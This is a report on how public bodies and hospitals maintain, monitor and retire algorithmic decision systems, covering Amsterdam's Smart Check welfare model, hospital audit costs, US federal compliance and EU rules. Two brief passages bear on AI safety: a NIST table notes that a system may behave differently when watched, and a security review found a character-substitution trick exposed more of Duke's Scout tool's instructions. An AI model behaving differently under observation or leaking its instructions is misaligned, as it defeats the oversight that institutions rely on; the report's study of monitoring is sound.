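Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and learned from 3,400 past investigations.

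In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop work on its welfare fraud model because it would affect people's rights without adding much value. The city removed some variables and continued. Its first test, that May, used applications already received and had no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers gave the training examples different weights to correct this, and the gap almost disappeared.

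The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the caseworkers' process at choosing which applications to investigate. The city's own account, published by openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to this account, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

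The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The disagreement over performance is harder to settle. Lighthouse Reports saw only totals that the city calculated, not individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

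Some of the project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because nobody could be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The decision came 20 months after the Participation Council's advice, but the model had affected real applicants for only a few months of that time.

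Amsterdam could stop this way because it had the capacity to evaluate the system. Before launch, it had measured errors by group. It had also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city had decided what the pilot had to show and kept it short, and the responsible official was willing to act on an uncertain result. Stopping was also relatively easy because the caseworkers could still do the screening. All this cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

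The outcome was orderly but not obviously fair, because the city went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that the choice was "a bit like no decision". An institution that tests its model carefully but does not test the process it falls back on may replace a known bias with one it no longer measures.

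### What caused the failures

Perfect maintenance would keep a system's data complete and its model as accurate as it was at deployment, but it would not make an unlawful rule lawful.

| System | Wrong from the start? | Degraded over time? | Lacked staff, money or an owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, the method was unlawful | No evidence | No, ministers had the power to stop it |
| MiDAS | Yes, it inferred weekly work from quarterly wages | No evidence | Partly, directors changed often |
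| Dutch risk model | Yes, it used nationality unlawfully | One indicator lost its value, and retraining removed it | Partly, early records were missing |
| Smart Check | Probably | Possibly, between the first test and the pilot | No |

None of the four cases supports the claim that missing maintenance capacity was the main cause of failure. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model would have failed even with perfect maintenance. Whether maintenance could have saved Smart Check is uncertain. More than half of its training examples were cases worth investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that raising the threshold could easily have reduced the excess investigations, but that this would not account for the reversal in bias. Applicants may have changed between the first test and the pilot, the bias correction may have worked only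 on the test data, or the reversal may have been partly chance.

Other cases also point to faults in the original design. Rotterdam dropped a welfare fraud model in 2023 after journalists exposed its biases. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have found these biases before launch by examining the categories the model used. Officials sometimes describe such design faults as malfunctions. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) recalls that staff at Stanford's medical centre blamed a "very complex algorithm" for offering COVID-19 vaccines to senior administrators before frontline workers, although the algorithm had followed the rules that decision-makers set.

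Four cases can't show how common each cause is, particularly since three are famous scandals. A model that gradually becomes less accurate is less likely to lead to a royal commission than one that sends 20,000 wrongful demands a week. Some systems are also left without money or an owner, as happened when the company behind Los Angeles's school chatbot collapsed.

The cases give some indirect support to making capacity a condition of deployment. To check a fraud finding properly, Michigan's agency needed to know which weeks a person had worked, but it had only quarterly wages, and employers were often reluctant to provide a weekly breakdown. If the agency had been required to show before launch how it would verify a sample of MiDAS's decisions, it would have discovered this problem. Robodebt had a similar gap, since no one can work out from a yearly income what someone earned in a given fortnight.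 A capacity requirement might therefore have blocked both systems, even though a lack of capacity did not cause their errors. The Dutch office would probably have met such a requirement, because it had staff to review the selected applications and retrain the model.

### Would monitoring have shortened the harm?

One reply is that even if maintenance could not have saved these systems, monitoring would have exposed their faults sooner. MiDAS is the strongest example. Within weeks of launch, one caseworker could have checked a random sample of 20 fraud findings, and at an error rate of 93%, 18 or 19 of them would have been wrong. MiDAS flagged about 2,400 cases a month on average, so stopping it after three months would have prevented about 46,000 accusations, though a minority of these were justified.

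However, a caseworker who checked by following the agency's practice would have averaged the same quarterly wages and confirmed most of the findings. Monitoring would have exposed the fault only if the caseworker had asked employers and claimants what happened each week, or asked a lawyer whether the practice was allowed.

The Dutch model would have looked successful on a monthly chart of its hit rate, the most obvious measure, because staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases it selected. But staff made those corrections under rules that the government later admitted it had applied too strictly, and the hit rate did not measure who was selected. Counting selections by nationality could have led officials to ask years earlier whether the model discriminated. Removing the nationality indicator would not have fully solved the problem, since a 2022 analysis found that another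 indicator, based on age and citizen number, also had a discriminatory effect.

In the Robodebt case, ministers already had the information. The government had legal advice from 2014 and many complaints from late 2016, so more monitoring data would have added little. If Porter had sought legal advice in early 2017 and acted on it, the scheme would have ended more than two and a half years earlier, and many people would have been spared a demand for money they did not owe. But that depended on a minister's willingness to ask for advice, which funding for monitoring cannot provide.

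So the reply is right about MiDAS, partly right about the Dutch model and mostly wrong about Robodebt. The reply is more convincing if monitoring includes legal review and outside checks. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that were cancelled after being used. Of these, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 of the 31 cancellations involved investigative or critical media coverage.

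Outsiders need their own access to the evidence, because a department under investigation may not answer truthfully. In 2017, Australia's ombudsman received misleading information and the Dutch data protection authority received a false denial. The Dutch benefits director corrected the denial 21 months later, in April 2019, the same month the authority's investigators visited the office, demanded documents and inspected the systems themselves.

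## How much staff, time and money does this take, and who has it?

One caseworker could have checked 20 of MiDAS's fraud findings by hand. A full audit of a clinical model takes much longer, and few institutions have recorded how long. Stanford recorded the time for its audit of two models that predict death within a year, which Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) describe in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*.

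### The hours in one audit

Epic supplied one of the models and Stanford built the other. The team tested Epic's model in primary care, and both models in inpatient oncology and hospital medicine. The project took 344 hours, an average of 115 for each of the three settings. KFF Health News mistakenly reported that average as the total for the two models. The hours were spread over eight to ten months because everyone involved had other work. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours per setting, since 40 of the 115 went on drafting and revising code and presentations.

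Collecting labels took up much of the time. Rather than wait to see who died, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year (or two years in primary care). In hospital medicine, the doctors needed about 7 hours to answer. Sending the requests and organising chocolates as a reward took 44 hours, and recording the answers took 3. That comes to about 8 minutes for each of the 409 labels, including one minute for the doctor to answer. The labels are also only a stand-in for deaths. In earlier studies, doctors' answers to similar questions identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died.

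The audit found that, at the thresholds Stanford tested, Epic's model flagged only 20% of the hospital medicine patients whom doctors considered likely to die, while Stanford's own model flagged 69%.

### What institutions pay each year

Yearly costs are harder to find. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, found no cost estimate from one hospital that another could safely use. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% implementation costs.

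The published figures measure different things. *FLARE* (2026) models the cost of running an in-house system for large vessel occlusion, a severe type of stroke, at 188,338 Canadian dollars a year. About half is for cloud computing and half is for one engineer who looks after only that system. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2025) puts payroll for some specialists at more than $100,000 a year and vendors' prices at $10,000 to $100,000 a year per product.

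An AI tool with a low price can still take a lot of staff work. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that offered a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. Ten people worked on installing it, training users and fixing problems. The paper adds that a hospital may also give a vendor rights to its patients' data in exchange for a tool, and the vendor can use that data to build and sell new models.

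Three hospitals in Taiwan together spent $1,871 to $2,464 a month on a language model that drafts nursing handovers, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. The study did not directly measure the work of monitoring the model. Diaz (2026) reports in *Mayo AI chief* that Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has found maintenance costs "far higher" than expected, despite the hospital group's long experience.

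### An estimate for ten models

None of these sources gives upkeep as a share of the purchase price, so the estimate below is based on hours of work. It assumes that a hospital uses ten risk models, that staff time costs $100 an hour including overheads, and that a full-time post is 1,800 hours a year.

| Work | Assumption | Basis | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks | 7.5 minutes per model, twice a week | Mayo's practice | 130 |
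| Yearly audit | 75 hours per model | Stanford's estimate for a repeat | 750 |
| Alarms | One a month per model, half a day each | Assumed | 480 |
| Updates | One a year per model, 40 hours to test and release | Assumed | 400 |
| Serious faults | Two a year in total, 80 hours each | Assumed | 160 |
| Tracking laboratory and software changes | 2 hours a week | Assumed | 104 |
| Oversight committee | Six people, 2 hours a month | Assumed | 144 |
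| **Total** | | | **2,168** |

The staff time costs $216,800. Adding an assumed $50,000 for monitoring software and data storage brings the total to about $267,000, or $27,000 per model. If the hospital audits only its three riskiest models each year, the total falls to about $214,000. If every audit takes 115 hours and alarms are twice as frequent, the total rises to $355,000.

The estimate leaves out the cost of licences, computing to run the models, building a monitoring platform (six months' work at Mayo) and retiring a system. It also leaves out the time nurses and doctors spend acting on scores. Systems that write text would cost more, because someone has to read samples of their output.

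Ten products cost between $100,000 and $1 million a year at the vendor prices Burns and colleagues quote. Upkeep would add about 27% to the bill for the most expensive products and would cost more than twice as much as the cheapest ones.

Most of this work depends on the number of models and hardly at all on the number of patients, so a hospital with 25,000 admissions a year would pay about $11 per admission, while one with 2,000 would pay $133. The staff time adds up to only 1.2 full-time posts, but it must be split among a clinician, a data scientist, someone who knows the data feeds and a manager who can stop a system, plus cover for holidays. A small hospital may be able to afford 1.2 posts but still be unable to hire each of these people for a fraction of their time.

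### What American hospitals report

The best national figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals funded by ASTP, the federal health technology office. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them.

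| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2023 | Used predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Using the leading records vendor | 87% | 90% |
| Using any other records vendor | 48% | 50% |

There are several reasons to treat the 79% with caution. Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little monitoring to report. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and nobody checked the answers. A hospital that checks a model once a year also counts the same as one that checks it twice a week, as Mayo does.

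Another 18% of the hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about monitoring, and only about 3% said they did none. Some of the 18% may have monitoring that the respondent didn't know about. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT can't say whether anyone monitors its models, that person probably wouldn't hear about a fault.

Three quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee (66%) and least often the IT staff (41%). A committee that meets monthly can set the rules for switching a model off, but it can't act on them between meetings.

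Published figures for 2023 differ, probably because they count hospitals differently. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, a study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73% for the same year, but 63% and 44% for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that stricter count, testing for accuracy rose to 71% in 2024 and testing for bias to 57%. The 2023 survey did not ask about monitoring after launch, so the two years can't be compared on that.

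The *Health Affairs* study also found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a hospital system or built their own models. Hospitals with fewer resources are therefore less likely to test, even though they have more reason to. Paige Nong, the study's lead author, points out that they buy models off the shelf that may have been designed for very different patients.

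More recent evidence is less systematic. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a 2026 account of discussions among health care leaders, says that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because no off-the-shelf tool both tracks performance continuously and compares groups of patients. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an agency panel that he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Stanford's audit suggests that his claim was too broad, though Stanford is not a typical hospital.

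### What practitioners told NIST

Other institutions struggle with this as well as hospitals. For a NIST report published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. The first included 33 experts from federal agencies, the second 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring.

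| Kind of monitoring | Question | One obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable answers to test it against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Users ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when watched |
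| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Rules keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | No agreed measures of benefit |

Some barriers affected every kind of monitoring. Attendees said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and long tasks done by AI agents are especially expensive to check. They found it hard to hire experts or train existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts risks "blind spots and overconfidence". When staff use AI tools through personal accounts, the institution doesn't know those tools are in use.

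A vendor has little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and may prefer not to disclose faults that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. Inside an institution, paperwork can delay people who want to monitor a system. One attendee described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from full ethics review. Stanford's audit faced a shorter delay in primary care, where getting approval to link patients to their doctors took nine hours of work and more than five weeks.

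The NIST report is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often it does. NIST's staff worked from notes of what attendees said, and many attended because they already worked on monitoring. The report gives no typical budget or staffing level, and it lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question.

### Sharing the burden

A hospital that can't staff all this work alone could share it with others, but whoever takes it on may have a reason to overlook problems.

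| Arrangement | What it can do cheaply | What stays with the hospital | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor monitors its own product | Compare all its customers and fix the model | Local data feeds, alerts and the decision to stop | The vendor loses sales if it reports a decline |
| Professional registry | Compare sites that use similar products | Sending data and acting on the results | The registry may depend on fees or goodwill from developers |
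| Regional service | Share data scientists and pool rare outcomes | Labels, local faults and the decision to stop | Large members may set priorities, and any member may hide poor results |
| Assurance laboratory | Test a product independently | Everything after the test | The laboratory may need repeat business from the vendors it tests |

Monitoring by the vendor is the easiest kind to arrange, and some already happens. Wang and Wang note that at UW Health in Wisconsin, the vendor's employees helped write the report on how staff monitored the vendor's note-writing tool. Those employees had knowledge that the hospital lacked, but a hospital should still keep its own copy of the data and be free to publish bad results.

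The most developed registry is Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched in November 2024. It collects the AI's results, information about patients and scans, and the output of radiologists' reports, then compares each site with national results for the same or similar products. ACR charges organisations new to its registries $500 to register, plus fees for some services. Because radiologists write reports anyway, the registry avoids much of the cost of labelling. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake, and the registry would then count the two as agreeing. Developers can also use Assess-AI, according to Fox's *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry*, so ACR should make clear who pays for it and who can see or challenge a site's results.

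Less evidence supports regional services, and Wang and Wang call the responsibilities of regional platforms a major knowledge gap. Assurance laboratories could save each hospital from running its own test before purchase, but one NIST attendee observed that outside evaluations "are often one-off events".

Sharing the analysis between hospitals would save only part of the work of an audit. Repeating Stanford's hospital medicine audit would take 81 hours, 54 of them for gathering labels from local doctors, so hospitals that shared the analysis would each save at most a third of the work.

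### How far AI lowers the cost

Using AI to read patients' records has recently become much cheaper, which could reduce the cost of labels for monitoring. Duke University's health system built Scout, a language model tool that answers questions about one patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that the median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September. Some of the saving came from limiting searches to two years of a patient's history, when users could previously search all of it. In a randomised trial in late 2025, clinicians using Scout completed tasks in 37.6% less time without losing accuracy, and a manual review of 187 of its claims found nothing made up. Scout's developers ran the study, which tested everyday questions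 about charts, not labels for monitoring.

A similar tool would save a lot of money if it could label outcomes. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% took nearly 2,200 charts in the earlier example, where 5% of patients had the outcome. At ten minutes a chart, staff would need 367 hours to review them, at a cost of $36,700 if their time costs $100 an hour. The same charts would cost $550 at $0.25 each, Scout's average cost per task in September.

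Small errors in those labels could still distort the result. Suppose the tool finds all 110 real cases but also wrongly marks 2% of the other 2,090 patients as cases, which adds 42. If the risk model flagged 80% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones, its sensitivity would appear to be 61% instead of 80%, and the hospital would investigate a decline that hadn't happened. A clinician could prevent this by checking the 152 charts that the tool marked as cases, which would take about 25 hours, plus a sample of the rest to look for missed cases. The total cost would still be far below $36,700.

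AI can also monitor other AI systems directly, as the five models at Stanford did for the brain-scan program. In early 2025, Stanford's chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, doubted that this would save labour, asking KFF Health News, "How many more people are we going to need?" Falling prices have weakened the objection about computing costs more than the objection about staffing. Scout itself needed a security review from January to April 2026. The reviewers could not extract one patient's data from another's record, but they found that the audit logs needed independent verification and that a character-substitution trick exposed more of Scout's instructions than Duke intended. Cheaper tasks also encouraged more use, and Scout's estimated weekly bill rose from $6,664 in its system-wide launch week to $11,926 three weeks later.

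Some labels will stay scarce no matter how little time or money it takes to read records, because the records don't contain the answer. If a patient dies at home or goes to another hospital, the chart may not show it. When staff treat a patient because of an alert, no tool can determine what would have happened otherwise. Deciding how many missed cases are tolerable is a clinical and ethical judgement, and an institution has to give someone the power to act on it.

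Fixing a problem that monitoring detects can take a lot of work. Wang and Wang report that at UW Health, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. The hospital's monitoring caught the drop, but staff then had to redesign the template, retrain the affected clinicians and change how they introduced new users to the tool.

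## What do laws and standards already require, and do institutions comply?

Few rules forbid institutions from running AI systems without maintenance and monitoring, so an institution that finds this work too expensive can usually skip it. The rule closest to a true precondition applies to US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to their most consequential AI or stop using it.

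### Comply or stop

The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. For every other high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment, if necessary by sending queries to a vendor's system it can't inspect
- write an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the person accepting the risk
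- monitor the system for changes in its performance, its data and the way staff use it
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public.

If a use does not meet these requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Each agency must also have a plan for suspending a high-impact system that performs badly. According to the copy in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), each agency's chief AI officer must set up processes to monitor high-impact systems, but the memorandum only recommends that agencies consider contract terms on monitoring. An agency can therefore have a duty to monitor a product without any right to the data needed to do so.

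An agency has three ways to keep a system running without the full list of required practices. It can call the system a pilot, if the use is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Finally, the agency can decide that the system is not high-impact. If the system falls in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as the medical functions of devices, the agency has to explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer and publish a summary.

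The chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency, so the person who rules on exemptions also has a reason to grant them.

### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines their answers with their published lists of AI uses, as reported in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

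| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Documented the practices for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported full compliance |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring protocols as unfinished |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
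| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The VA's response is the best evidence that a deadline can get compliance work done, or at least documented. The VA filled in nine compliance fields for each of the 90 uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field doesn't show that the monitoring is effective, and NASA's entry shows that an agency can claim compliance even when its own list contradicts the claim.

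The number of systems the rule stopped is harder to determine. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but neither agency named one in its statement. FedScoop does not report why the VA withdrew its four.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one of the few in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so the tool probably didn't need a waiver. The rarity of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because reclassifying a system takes less work than justifying a waiver every year.

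### Deciding that the rule does not apply

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and Government Executive (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies ruled that another 110 uses OMB presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four counted as high-impact.

The usual reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision. Homeland Security, for example, excluded a tool made by the data company Palantir because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reports. Some exclusions are reasonable, since an office assistant that tidies up documents doesn't need an appeals process. Others depend on how an agency describes a tool. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compares two entries from the Department of Health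 and Human Services (HHS) for software that reads reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In the 2024 entry, HHS said the tool would recommend which reports to handle first, and placed it under the stricter rules of the time. A very similar entry for 2025 left out the recommendations, and HHS judged that use not to be high-impact. HHS cited a staff shortage as one reason for the backlog the tool was meant to reduce.

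Of the nearly 450 AI uses HHS listed, it classified only two as high-impact, and neither was in operation. Under that classification, it had almost nothing to bring into compliance by April.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. It wanted to help agencies it considered overly cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets a job.

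Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. M-25-21 itself says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In the Dutch benefits case described earlier, a staff member made each decision, but the model still determined who had to wait for their money. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine. That test would cover many more systems, including some harmless ones, so low-risk systems would need lighter requirements.

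OPM's reading also assumes that officials have time for an independent review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture doubts this can continue. If staff cuts lead officials to sign off without an independent review, the reason for excluding the tool no longer applies, but the process does not require the agency to reclassify it.

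### After the deadline

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had now filled in most of the missing information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* also found changes that reduced what the public could see. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the entries on its safeguards. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025.

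The department did retire some systems, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. It is unclear from the list whether the department retired it because of the deadline, poor performance or something else.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have found gaps that the published lists did not show. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools that VA staff may use with patient information. In one collection of shared instructions for these tools, 79 of 135 were clinical, and staff most commonly used them to draft notes and summarise care. The VA had classed a dedicated note-writing tool with similar functions as high-impact, but not the chat tools, which its leaders compared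 to search engines. Its 90 documented uses therefore left out the chat tools, although they did some of the same work.

The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses and that its AI governance board had never met. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a dispute over a pilot that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's list. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

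Both inspectors got agencies that had been judging their own systems to commit to changes. M-25-21 has no equivalent check. OMB can ask for reports and explanations, but the memorandum sets no penalty and gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by a system can't rely on it in court. A stricter precondition would also burden some agencies more than others. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with fewer resources may struggle to build the same safeguards, including some whose tools most affect poor communities. The threat to switch a system off is meant for those agencies, but an agency with too few staff to monitor its AI may also have too few to work without it.

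### Europe's duties and their delay

The European Union's AI Act applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and divides duties between the deployer and the provider, which is usually the vendor. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must use and monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

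Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, but that may not be long enough. The housing office in the earlier example would need to keep its logs for a year, because applicants have that long to appeal.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's lifetime. Some of that data has to come from deployers, so a provider whose deployers measure little won't learn that its product has got worse. Deployers in turn rely on the provider's instructions, and a hospital with vague ones won't know what to measure. The Act doesn't require every deployer to calculate accuracy for itself, which is sensible for a clinic with ten cases a month but leaves a gap if the provider monitors poorly.

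Like M-25-21, the Act exempts some listed systems from the strict duties, for instance those that do not materially influence decisions. But this exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a model like the Dutch one, which scored individual applicants, would almost certainly remain high-risk no matter how many officials reviewed its selections.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no record of compliance to judge. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review notes that these products include medical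 devices.

Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives some private deployers a reason to keep an ageing model instead of replacing it with a better one.

### Hospitals and medical devices

American hospitals have plenty of advice on monitoring AI, but little of it is binding. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on responsible use. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) lists the guidance's seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.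 The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

The VA, a large health system, was far from meeting this requirement when its inspector general finished gathering evidence in February 2026. Its safety reporting system had no specific way to report a problem with AI, and staff had no way to label notes that AI had written. Without labels, investigators could not search for a pattern of errors across patients. The VA has since begun changing the reporting system.

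Radiologists have a more precise standard, but its wording is inconsistent. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) speaks for professional societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. One passage says that institutions should re-evaluate the performance of every model in clinical use at least once a year, but another calls only for a yearly review of whether an assessment is needed. That review might take an afternoon, whereas re-evaluating every model corresponds to the yearly audits that were the largest item in the cost estimate for ten models.

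Brady and colleagues also recommend repeating local tests whenever the manufacturer releases a new version. They want each institution to decide in advance whom to notify if a model fails and how to work during the investigation. They admit that building a continuous monitoring system would probably cost too much for most institutions, and suggest shared registries as a cheaper option. The national hospital survey described earlier doesn't show how many radiology departments follow this advice.

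Medical device manufacturers have firmer duties, but these are mainly to report harm. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no specific requirement for manufacturers to track an AI product's performance over time. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a response, but the request creates no obligations. A predetermined change control plan sets conditions only for updates that a manufacturer has chosen to plan.

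Consistent with this, Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. The underlying review checked the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices for mention of a prospective study after approval, so the figure measures only what the summaries report. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in a summary, and others may have promised a study they never completed. Either way, a hospital choosing between products usually can't learn from the public file whether anyone will keep checking them.

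### What banks have done since 2011

Banks have had rules for their models much longer than hospitals have. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models used for purposes such as lending and measuring risk. The agencies told banks to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, compare predictions with what later happened, and review each model at least once a year.

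Under the guidance, the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and a bank should have a contingency plan in case a vendor stops supporting a model. Most AI rules don't address these problems. The guidance has no fines of its own, but examiners inspect the banks and can require them to correct any problems the examiners find, which is a much stronger check than asking an agency to update a public list.

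The guidance has not prevented serious failures. In January 2012, nine months after it appeared, a trading unit of JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model of how much it could lose in a day. The model roughly halved the unit's reported risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that staff had run the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated market volatility. The bank's reviewers had approved the model after limited testing. The unit later lost about $6 billion, though the faulty model was only one of the causes.

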